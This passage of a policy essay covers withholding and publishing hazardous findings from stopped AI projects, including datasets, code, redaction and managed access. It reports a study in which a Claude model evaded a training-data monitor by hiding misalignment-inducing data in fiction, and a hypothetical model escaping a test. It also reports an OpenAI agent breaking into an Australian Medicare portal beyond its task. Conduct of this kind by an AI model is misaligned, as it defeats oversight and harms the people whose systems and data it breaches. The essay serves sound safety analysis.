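Luccioni and colleagues studied six datasets that their creators had withdrawn or partly removed, and found no consistent practice. They propose that the owner publish a report with six parts:

1. **Reasons.** Why the owner is withdrawing the dataset, and whom it could harm.
2. **Plan.** How the owner will cut off access, warn users and deal with derived datasets.
3. **Appeals.** How users can object, and who will answer them.
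4. **Timeline.** When each step will happen.
5. **Later access.** Who may still use the copy that the owner keeps, and for what.
6. **Publication check.** How conferences will confirm that authors haven't used the data without permission.

They also recommend giving each dataset a permanent identifier, so that people who look it up after its removal find the report. Only about 3% of computer vision datasets had one, according to research they cite. Finally, they want a major conference or professional body to run a central register of withdrawn datasets.

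The framework by Luccioni and colleagues needs some changes for hazardous data. In its worked example, a fictional laboratory announces that it will remove a collection of six million faces in 30 days, which gives users time to object. If the data could help someone attack a hospital, the same notice would give people time to download it, so the developer should block downloads first and hear appeals afterwards. The framework does allow faster action and less detail where disclosure could cause more harm.

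A public explanation can also attract people who want to misuse the data. A clear notice might have persuaded many users of the face datasets to stop, since most were ordinary researchers, but a notice that a dataset is unusually good at teaching models to hack will interest people who had never heard of it. If only twenty laboratories have the data, the developer should contact them privately and ask each to confirm deletion in writing. If thousands of people have it, a public notice is unavoidable, but it can give the reason in general terms.

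Since 2022, researchers have produced more guidance, but the field still lacks a central register of withdrawn datasets that everyone uses. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, now tells authors not to use withdrawn datasets except to audit or criticise them, and refers them to a list of known cases. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) advises researchers to plan for possible dataset withdrawals and to ask at each stage of a project where their data came from. However, Papers with Code, a popular index that had marked MS-Celeb-1M as withdrawn, closed in 2025.

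*Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) applies a similar process to benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. It would also let a government agency or industry group withdraw a benchmark that its creators have abandoned. This would be useful for a stopped project, because a few years later nobody may be left on the team to publish a notice or answer questions.

### Training data that researchers make hazardous on purpose

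In October 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that deliberately produced dangerous training data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it would pursue aims its developers didn't want. The data also had to get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen its real training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

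The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker by letting it practise on the monitor, which a real attacker normally couldn't do. Anthropic also has defences other than screening. The result shows that this type of monitor has a weakness, but not that anyone could corrupt a commercial Claude model this way. Anthropic never deployed the misaligned models.

Anthropic published the aim, the set-up, the result and the general disguise that worked, which was fiction. *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic withheld the monitor's prompt, the written instructions for the AI model that does the screening, because it was based on a monitor in real use. That was sensible. Claude succeeded by practising against the monitor, so an attacker with the prompt could have a model practise in much the same way. Knowing that fiction is a good disguise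 helps other developers improve their screening and gives attackers only a hint.

Deciding what to do with the training data is harder. Balcells Obeso and colleagues suggest using examples like these to test and improve future monitors, so defenders need them. But an attacker could also use them unchanged. Anthropic could ask Claude to write more, so it wouldn't lose much by deleting most of them. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a small set in restricted storage and let vetted monitor developers use it.

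Other researchers publish everything. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), which concerns how well-behaved training data can make a model misbehave, comes with all the data, code and prompts needed to reproduce its results. Full publication makes a surprising result much easier to check, and is easier to justify when the material doesn't reveal the details of a defence that a company relies on.

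An accident may be more likely than an attack. An engineer collecting text for the company's next model could include the hazardous files without realising what they are. The usual screening might not catch them, because Claude wrote them to get past it. The company should keep such data outside storage its training systems can read.

Researchers can also add a canary string, a unique random code that developers can use to find marked documents and filter them out of training data. This only works if the training software checks for the code. It fails if someone rewrites the text or copies part of a document without the code, or if an attacker deletes the code.

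### Code, forks and notebooks

Most of a stopped project's code consists of general tools, such as programs that load data, divide training among thousands of chips or draw graphs. These tools pose almost no danger, and other teams may need them.

Test suites need more protection, since a leak would spoil them for checking later models.

The dangerous code is usually a small part of the whole. It includes the scoring program that sets the model's rewards, simulated targets for the model to practise on, and tools that help it carry out an attack. In MegaSyn, the crucial change was to the scoring. A change like that can be made in a settings file, so reviewers should read settings files as carefully as long programs. If an expert could rewrite the dangerous part in a day, destroying it achieves little, but there is no reason to keep it either. If it contains months of careful adjustment, it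 may be the most valuable thing left other than the weights.

Deleting a dangerous file from a project tracked with Git, the system that most programmers use to track changes, leaves the file in the project's history. Staff can rewrite that history, but colleagues who have copied the repository (the project's folder and its history) normally still have the old history and may upload it again by mistake. It is safer to copy the approved files into a new repository with no history, then seal or destroy the old one.

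Forks are separate copies of a repository that people make to develop their own versions. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, deleting a private repository also deletes its private forks, but deleting a public repository leaves its public forks online. In both cases, copies downloaded to people's own computers remain. Before deleting anything, the company should list the forks and everyone who has had access, because the list may be hard to reconstruct later.

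Researchers use notebooks to write short pieces of code and see the results underneath. A notebook normally saves both in the same file, so ten harmless lines of code may be followed by a complete attack program or a list of toxic molecules. Someone who reads only the code would group the file with the general tools. Reviewers should therefore remove the saved results before classifying a notebook, or treat the whole notebook as an output.

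Copies of the code may also be in automatic build systems, in packaged versions that staff made to run the software on other machines, and in the search indexes of AI coding assistants. Notebooks in particular tend to end up on laptops and in personal cloud accounts. Each team member should go through their own devices with someone from security before moving to another project, while they still remember what they copied.

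## Deciding whether to publish the findings

A developer that stops a hazardous project should usually say publicly that it stopped and why, because other developers may otherwise start the same project. It should be much more reluctant to publish how the hazardous part worked. Some findings would greatly help both attackers and defenders, and the developer shouldn't decide alone whether to publish those.

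### How true information can do harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Three of his categories matter most for a stopped project:

- **Data hazard.** Specific details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the code of a working cyberattack.
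- **Idea hazard.** A general idea is enough, because a capable person can work out the details. Sometimes it is enough to show that something is possible, as with the first nuclear bomb.
- **Attention hazard.** The information is already public, but someone points out how dangerous it is. An attacker has countless methods to choose from, and this saves the trouble of searching.

A developer can deal with a data hazard by leaving out the data. That doesn't help with an idea hazard, and a developer that announces "we stopped because the model could do this" has already released the idea.

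Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Someone who sees a company working hard to hide a method may conclude the method is worth having.

Bostrom catalogues the ways information can do harm and deliberately doesn't weigh those harms against the benefits. A finding that counts as an information hazard therefore deserves a close look, but it may still be worth publishing.

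### The case for publishing

Defenders can't prepare for a danger that nobody has told them about. OpenAI, for example, would have found it harder to connect its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in if Hugging Face had kept quiet.

Publishing also lets outsiders find mistakes. A developer may be wrong about why its model misbehaved, or about whether it was dangerous. Independent checks seem to be rare even for published work, and secret findings will probably get fewer. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten papers on AI safety and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its main claim. This was a small pilot with one assessor, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%.

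Companies also have reasons for secrecy that are unrelated to safety. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders couldn't tell how much each reason mattered. A company that has stopped a hazardous project has further reasons for secrecy, because the findings may embarrass it or help someone sue it.

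### The case against publishing

Attackers can read a published paper too, and nobody can take it back. The findings of a stopped project may be especially useful to them because the team has already paid to find out which methods work.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who gain most from a publication because they can use the finding but couldn't have discovered it themselves. They fall between very weak attackers, who can't use it, and very capable ones, who don't need the publication. Who is in this zone depends on what the developer releases. An idea helps a strong team that hadn't thought of it, code helps people with less skill, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

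Research meant for defence can also help attackers. In 2019, researchers built Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, and a detector for those articles. When they used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the common argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because every group could use that excuse. Each group should instead ask what decision it would want the whole field to make. This rule works well for researchers who might follow one another's example. But secrecy achieves less if attackers are likely to make the discovery themselves, and Shevlane and Dafoe treat that as a separate consideration.

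### Why AI may differ from software security

People who find a flaw in software usually tell the maker first and the public later. This generally works well because the maker can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers might also have found the flaw without help.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers borrowed this custom without checking whether it suited their field. They compare AI with a case from 2003, when a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key. Fixing the problem would have been expensive because it meant replacing the locks by hand, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

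Misuse of AI can exploit weaknesses that are very hard to fix. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, from a security point of view, publication does more harm than good in a significant fraction of risky AI research. They support this with examples and reasoning, not a count of cases, and they leave out the general benefits of open science.

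Since 2020, some of the most worrying models have begun to attack software, and the old custom does suit the individual flaws they find. OpenAI followed it when it reported the flaws that Astra had discovered. But AI has also increased the number of known flaws in some critical software more than tenfold, and a maker with a few programmers can't fix ten times as many in the same few weeks.

Second, an attacker can now use a coding model to turn a paper's description into a working program. This brings less skilled people into the Goldilocks zone, so publishing a method but withholding the code gives less protection than it would have in 2020. Defenders can use the same models to write fixes, but they still have to get people to install them.

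Third, other people may rediscover a secret method using little computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end AI chips to develop about half of the technical innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Checking that an idea still works in a very large model takes far more computing power, so secrecy may delay a competitor without stopping it.

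On balance, Shevlane and Dafoe's warning is right about methods for making a model dangerous, because nobody can patch a training method. The warning applies less strongly to a specific software flaw. The findings from the hypothetical Kestrel project illustrate the difference.

| Finding | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel planned working attacks on hospital networks | Some, because it confirms that this is possible | A lot: hospitals and other developers can prepare | Yes, in general terms |
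| How Kestrel reached the internet during a test | Little, once the company has closed the gap | A lot: other developers can check their own test environments | Yes |
| The software flaws it exploited | A lot, until hospitals install fixes | A lot: the makers can fix them | Tell the makers first, and publish once most hospitals have the fixes |
| The training method that gave it this ability | A lot | Little | No |

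### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that dangerous information is too likely to come out when several groups can each release it alone, even if all of them mean well. In an example from the paper, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of the team want to keep it secret, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

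Suppose ten groups have made the same dangerous discovery, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 65%.

| Groups with the discovery | Chance that at least one wrongly publishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

The most optimistic group makes the decision for everyone, just as the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win an auction. A sensible group would therefore demand more evidence of a benefit when it knows that others have made the same discovery and stayed silent. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, each of four groups should publish only if its estimate of the benefit is larger than the typical error in such estimates.

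The 65% figure assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. AI companies hire from one another and read the same research, so they will often make the same mistake. If they always did, the chance would stay at 10% however many groups there were. The real figure is probably between 10% and 65%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which a group in this position should make itself less likely to act alone. One way is to vote. In the example above, the chance that at least six of the ten groups wrongly favour publication is about 1 in 6,800. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop certain genetic engineering experiments until they could discuss the dangers together. They met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines.

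An AI company that stops a secret project may not know who else has made the same discovery, and it can't ask around without revealing the discovery. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a group in this position imagine how the others would vote on whether to publish. That is better than ignoring the others, but it relies on a guess.

### What silence costs

Keeping the findings secret can also lead to another company starting a similar project. Suppose a company stops Kestrel without telling anyone, and each of ten other companies independently has a 10% chance of starting a similar project in the next year. The chance that at least one does is 65%. If a public warning reduced each company's chance to 5%, the overall chance would fall to 40%.

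But the warning might also give someone the idea. If nine companies became more careful but the tenth became keen and had a 50% chance of starting, the chance that at least one would start would be 68%, slightly higher than with no warning. A developer therefore has to think about its most reckless likely reader as well as the typical one. If it can identify the companies that might repeat the project, it could warn the careful ones privately.

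US law addresses a similar problem in medicine. The sponsors of many drug and device trials must post their results in a public register, normally within a year of collecting the main data. If they stop a trial early after enrolling at least one person, they must still post the results and say why they stopped. Otherwise, another company could unknowingly give patients a treatment that had already harmed people. Many sponsors still report late or not at all.

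AI has no equivalent of the registers for drug trials. A company that stops a project before it causes harm outside the company may leave no public record of it. A register for AI would need more exceptions, because findings from a stopped AI project could show people how to hurt others, which the results of a failed drug trial rarely do. Navaie points out that drug companies publish their trial plans and data on side effects, but not how to make the drug. A register of stopped AI projects could similarly record the danger and the reason for stopping, but leave out the method.

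### The bird flu papers

The best-known dispute over publishing dangerous research began in September 2011. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands told a conference in Malta that his team had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. He called the modified virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had reached a similar result by a different method.

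By January 2012, H5N1 had killed 340 of the 577 people with laboratory-confirmed infections. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* notes that some scientists thought the true death rate was much lower, because mild cases rarely get tested. The natural virus did not spread easily between people, but the experiments suggested that it could gain that ability.

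Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The journals asked the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts. It wanted the authors to remove the details needed to repeat the work and to share them only with authorised researchers. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, nobody had previously withheld the results of publicly funded research in this way after submission.

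In January 2012 the papers' main authors and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. They extended it, and it lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

The board reversed its advice in March 2012, after the authors revised both papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's. A World Health Organization meeting in February had favoured full publication. The revised papers made the limits of the danger clearer, and the board had heard more about how the results could help people watch for dangerous mutations in wild birds. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* explains that all the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in nature, though not together in one strain. Nobody had found a practical way to give the missing details only to those who needed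 them. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

It is hard to say which vote was right. No known attack has used the papers, but that is weak evidence about such a rare event. The review clearly came too late, though. When the board first voted, the scientists had finished the work and one of them had described it at a conference, so the board could protect only the details. Ehrlich complained in *H5N1* (2014) that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research.

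### GPT-2 and what followed

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually convincing text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Critics of OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model gave conflicting reasons. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first objected that such models weren't dangerous. When his team later published a similar model in full, he argued that they were dangerous and that researchers needed access to them to build defences. Two master's students at Brown University copied GPT-2 and published their version before OpenAI released the full one, to show that withholding it was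 futile.

The students showed that a delay doesn't last long when outsiders can afford to repeat the work. Training one of today's best models costs far more, so withholding weights now delays outsiders longer than it did in 2019. But a useful training trick can still spread quickly.

GPT-2 also turned out much less harmful than OpenAI had feared. That doesn't make the delay a mistake, because OpenAI could end it at any time and used the time to look for misuse. The delay did have a drawback, since people who remember a false alarm are less likely to believe the next warning.

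The Partnership on AI, a group of companies, universities and charities, made six recommendations in 2021. It asked researchers to report more about their models and to discuss possible harm as a normal part of their work. It asked laboratory heads to review risks earlier and to praise staff who identify them. It asked conferences and journals to consider possible harm in ordinary peer review and to set up a separate process for the riskiest papers.

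The advice to review risks earlier addresses the main failure in the bird flu case. But the recommendations are voluntary and mostly concern people who want to publish, so conference review would not cover a company that has stopped a project and plans to say nothing about it.

### Review committees and publication levels

Navaie's July 2026 paper contains a more detailed procedure, in which a committee has to approve each decision to withhold something. Its members are the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert. For results that will inform a decision to release or regulate a model, Navaie wants a permanent body that keeps minutes.

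The committee has to answer five questions in writing:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale?
2. How plausible is this, and how bad would it be?
3. Could removing details or limiting access reduce the risk?
4. How much will the researchers release?
5. When, or under what conditions, will someone reconsider?

Any missing answer is a reason to refuse permission to withhold the material. A public log then records what kind of material the researchers withheld, how much they released, the date for review and the names of the committee members. Anyone can challenge the decision, and a second committee then reviews it. At least half of the second committee's members must be new.

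This is only a proposal so far, but it would make it harder for a company to justify secrecy with vague claims about safety. The public log is the most useful part, because outsiders can at least learn that something is being kept secret and whom to ask about it. For an especially dangerous project, though, even a log entry could attract attention, so it may have to be vague or delayed. As with decisions about the weights, the lead researcher should give evidence but not vote. A second committee with no members from the first would be more convincing.

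Committees should also avoid giving every member a veto. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also applies in reverse, because when any one person can block something, one person's mistake is enough to block it. If each of five members has an independent 10% chance of wrongly opposing a useful paper, a committee that must agree unanimously to publish will block it 41% of the time. A majority vote would block it less than 1% of the time.

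Starace and colleagues instead base the rules for publishing on the level of risk, in a four-level framework for research on deceptive AI. Each level includes the rules of the levels below it.

| Level | Main rules for publication |
|---|---|
| 1: minimal risk | Disclose the deception and the ethical issues |
| 2: moderate risk | Describe the method only in general terms, and discuss possible misuse |
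| 3: high risk | Get an outside review first; publish ways to detect and counter the deception along with the dangerous ability |
| 4: maximum risk | Notify the government, pass an outside security audit and remove critical details; consider not publishing at all |

At level 4, researchers must also watch for misuse after publication and promise to publish countermeasures if they find any.

Fixed rules are quicker than a committee and harder to bend, but the level 3 rule could block important warnings. The "sleeper agents" researchers, for example, might never have been able to report that the standard defences had failed if they had needed a working defence first. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that they are asking for something nobody yet knows how to do. A better rule would let researchers publish a general warning and withhold the method until a defence exists.

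Results from tests of dangerous abilities similarly need to be separated from the methods used to get them. If a company discovers that its new model could help criminals, its competitors benefit from knowing, because they can check their own models. But testers also develop methods to draw out abilities that a model doesn't normally show, and some of these methods make the model more dangerous. OpenAI published the scores from its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, but only an outline of the training used in them.

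### Authors, laboratories, journals and governments

Four kinds of people can decide whether to publish, and each tends to go wrong in a different way.

| Who decides | Main strength | How the decision fails |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Understand the work best | One optimist can publish for everyone; careers depend on publishing |
| Laboratory | Can step in before anyone writes a paper | May hide embarrassing results or protect trade secrets |
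| Journal or conference | Has no stake in the project | Sees the work late; authors can post it online instead |
| Government | May have secret information about attackers; can enforce its decision | May keep too much secret or use the findings itself; has no power abroad |

The US government has some powers to keep private research secret, but they are poorly suited to AI. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment someone thinks of it. No such rule covers AI. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep a patent application secret if publishing it would threaten national security, but a company can avoid this by not applying for a patent. The government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, which leaves out most of what a private AI company discovers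 with its own money.

Export controls can also restrict publication. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before he could send his revised bird flu paper to *Science*. US rules can also restrict sending technical information abroad, but they generally don't cover information that is already public.

Even a strict secrecy law can fail to prevent publication. In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its journalists had pieced the design together themselves because they thought nuclear secrecy was preventing public debate. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine then published its article.

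Scher discusses a much broader power as one of 28 possible ways to enforce an international halt to the most advanced AI research. The organisations most likely to break the halt would have to submit their results to inspectors before publishing them, and software could do some of the checking. Scher warns that without safeguards, governments could misuse such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A government could also use the review to collect dangerous methods for its own hackers.

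An international system would at least avoid a weakness of national laws. Bostrom and colleagues note that if each country decides separately, the most optimistic country is the most likely to allow publication, so national laws only move the unilateralist's curse from laboratories to governments.

For most stopped projects, the laboratory should make the decision through a committee made up mostly of outside members, before any staff give talks about the work. If the findings could help someone kill large numbers of people or attack essential services, the laboratory should also consult the government. But the government shouldn't have an unlimited veto. Any secrecy order should have an end date, and the laboratory should be able to appeal it in court.

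An employee may still believe that the company is hiding a serious danger. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of the other people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them, so it seems that Ellsberg should have stayed silent under Bostrom and colleagues' own principle. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote could include outsiders, who might have supported him. An AI company's employee can often avoid this dilemma by going to a regulator first, as California's SB 53 allows. If the regulator does nothing, the employee can still go to the press.

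## Publishing part of the findings

A developer that can't safely publish everything it learned from a stopped project can usually publish a general warning, give the details only to people who can act on them, and say openly what it is withholding. It should warn anyone in immediate danger before it finishes investigating or decides what else to release.

### Six ways to share findings

The options in this table run from the least open to the most open. Navaie proposes a similar ladder with four levels.

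| Option | What it protects | Who can still check the claim | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell only the affected parties or the government | Nearly everything, including the project's existence | The recipients | The warning arrives late, or reaches nobody who can act on it |
| Share among AI laboratories | Details that the public doesn't have | Rivals with the staff and computing power to repeat the tests | A rival uses the method; everyone else hears nothing |
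| Managed access (only vetted people get the material, under stated conditions) | The details most useful to an attacker | Approved researchers | The vetting admits the wrong person or keeps out a critic |
| Redacted paper | The missing passages | Any reader can check the reasoning, but not what depends on the missing parts | The developer removes embarrassing material, or readers work out the gaps |
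| Delayed release | Everything, until a set date or a fix | At first nobody, later everybody | The fix never comes, or somebody else publishes first |
| Full release | Nothing | Anyone with the skills and equipment | Attackers use the findings, and nobody can take them back |

A private warning works best when only the recipient can fix the problem. If the hypothetical Kestrel model found a way into one hospital's network, only that hospital would need the details.

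AI companies already share some information about threats. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people who tried to use Claude for hacking, influence operations, biological misuse and other harm. The company stopped them and passed intelligence to authorities and other companies "where appropriate". Its competitors have little reason to misuse this information because they want to block the same people. But a training method from a stopped project may also make a model better at ordinary programming, which would give competitors a commercial reason to copy it. Kestrel's company therefore shouldn't share its method, even with other laboratories.

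Redaction protects a detail only if readers can't work it out from the rest of the paper. A chart or a list of references may reveal it. Before publishing, the developer can ask a skilled outsider who hasn't seen the original to fill in the gaps in the redacted draft, using a good AI model.

A delay in publishing needs both a condition and a final date for review. If Kestrel's company promises to publish a flaw "once hospitals have fixed it", and the software's maker has gone out of business, the condition may never be met. On the final date, the committee that approved the delay should have to decide again.

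Full release makes sense for findings that help defenders much more than attackers, such as a mistake in a test environment that the company has since corrected.

### AI-designed proteins and DNA orders

A developer can combine several of these options, as a Microsoft-led team did after finding a weakness in the checks on DNA orders. Many companies make DNA to order and use screening software to spot orders that could produce a dangerous protein, mostly by comparing each order with known threats. AI tools can redesign such a protein so that the software doesn't recognize it, though the protein might still work.

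Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began the work with Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, and David Baker, a protein designer at the University of Washington, before a workshop in October 2023. According to The Tech (2025), they used AI to redesign ricin, a plant poison, and sent the sequences to four DNA companies. Nearly all the potentially harmful sequences passed screening. At the workshop, the US National Security Council's biosecurity lead told them they probably shouldn't distribute their paper.

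Horvitz and his colleagues kept the project confidential for about two years. For 10 months they worked with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to test the software and develop updates, as Horvitz recounts in Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025). They published only after the updates were in wide use.

For the full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used computers to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 dangerous proteins and ran them through four screening tools. They made none of the proteins. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that in every case, AI-designed versions got past at least one tool, and that the updated software flagged 97% of the versions that computer predictions rated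 most likely to work.

#### How IBBIS controls the withheld material

Before publishing, the team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full transparency so that other scientists could repeat and extend the work, while others wanted the team to publish less. The team published the paper in *Science* in October 2025 but left out some of the data and code, which it gave to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva.

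IBBIS sorts the material into several tiers by how dangerous it could be, with low-risk summaries at the bottom, sensitive technical data in the middle and critical software at the top. Researchers who want access must state their identity, employer and planned use of the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement written for their case that includes a promise not to pass the material on.

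The team also gave IBBIS an endowment meant to pay for storage and vetting permanently. Without one, a stopped AI project is likely to have trouble funding its archive, because a company may lose interest in paying for something that earns nothing. If IBBIS has to close, another trusted organisation is supposed to take over.

IBBIS can also declassify material when the risk subsides. Horvitz's announcement gives no date or test for this, and the risk could rise or fall. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested the four updated screening tools on harder cases in a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two coped well without further changes, and two needed upgrades. The study warns that better design tools could eventually make this kind of screening ineffective, but it also cites laboratory work with harmless proteins suggesting that current AI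 tools may not be able to make a protein that both works and evades the updated software.

Since nobody can predict which side will improve faster, IBBIS should review the material on fixed dates but not promise a release date. The team also put the data from the follow-up study under IBBIS's control.

#### What other projects can copy

During the bird flu dispute of 2012, nobody had found a practical way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them. The IBBIS arrangement is a practical way to do this, because it lets approved scientists check the work without giving everybody the data. Horvitz believes that *Science* is the first leading journal to formally endorse such a system.

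But IBBIS isn't a completely independent gatekeeper. One of its staff, Tessa Alexanian, co-authored both studies, and the team behind the studies funded IBBIS's endowment. A sceptic who wants the data therefore has to ask an organisation that helped produce the results. IBBIS may well treat critics fairly, but a rejected applicant should be able to appeal to someone who had no part in the research.

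Vetting can also delay people who urgently need the material. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this issue with a proposed five-tier system for restricting data on dangerous pathogens. A two-week wait matters little to most researchers but could matter a great deal in the first month of an epidemic or during a cyberattack. A custodian should have a faster route for emergencies and decide in advance who can use it.

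Every approved user is another possible source of a leak. If 20 researchers each have an independent 1% chance of leaking their copy in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. As with stored weights, the custodian can reduce this risk by having researchers work on its own machines.

Managed access suits software as well as data. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter) proposes it for AI tools that people could misuse to engineer pathogens. Managed access would suit Kestrel's attack programs but not its training method, which defenders rarely need.

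### Redactions that outsiders can question

Readers can't judge a redaction they don't know about. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* offers a useful approach to this problem, although it covers the company's regular reports on the risks of its models rather than stopped projects in particular.

In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to keep redactions to a minimum and gives four main grounds for making them:

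- **Law.** Export controls, national security rules or a contract may forbid disclosure.
- **Intellectual property.** The company may want to protect trade secrets, including details of its models and training methods.
- **Public safety.** Someone could use the information to cause harm.
- **Privacy.** The information may concern identifiable people.

The list isn't exhaustive, and the second ground is unrelated to preventing harm, so it is important for a company to say which ground it is using. Since July 8, 2026, Anthropic has had to disclose that each redaction exists. It also aims to give a brief reason for each, though it warns that many reasons will be "very high-level".

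A developer can state how much it has withheld, why, and when readers can ask again, without revealing the withheld details. For example, instead of "Some details omitted for safety", which gives readers almost no information, it could write "Four pages omitted on how the model gained administrator access; the software's maker is still working on a fix; next review in March."

#### When Anthropic needs an outside review

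Anthropic requires outside review of its risk reports only in some cases.

| Situation | Is outside review required? |
|---|---|
| The report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted" | Yes, by at least one reviewer |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review | Yes, though the review may stay private |
| The report covers a highly capable model but has only minor redactions | No |
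| The report is heavily redacted but covers only less capable models | No |
| The company stopped the model before anyone deployed it | No; Anthropic doesn't have to include it in a risk report |

A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. A report is "significantly redacted" if someone who read only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

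Anthropic says it is working towards regular outside review, but so far such review is required only in the cases in the first two rows. A model could be very good at helping people make biological weapons without being "highly capable" in this sense, so Anthropic could redact most of a report on it without having to bring in an outside reviewer.

When there is a review, the rules are fairly strong. Reviewers must understand how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, and must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic shows them everything it legally can, although it may divide the report among several reviewers. It asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can't reveal confidential information, but they can criticise the company's conclusions and how it handled the review.

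The reviewers consider how much Anthropic has redacted, whether they accept its reasons, and whether it has reasonably balanced its own interests with the public's. They also consider whether the missing material affects any of their disagreements with the report. This last question is the most useful because it distinguishes a harmless omission from one that hides a weak argument.

Employees provide another check. At least 200 of them receive the full report, so they can object if the public version misleads people.

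A developer that stops a hazardous project should adopt most of these rules but require outside review more often. It should bring in a reviewer whenever it withholds information that readers would need to judge why it stopped the project or whether the danger is over. Unlike a released model, a stopped one will probably never be available for outsiders to test.

### Warning people who are already at risk

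People who may be in danger shouldn't have to wait for a redacted report. OpenAI's handling of a break-in at an Australian government website shows what can go wrong.

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

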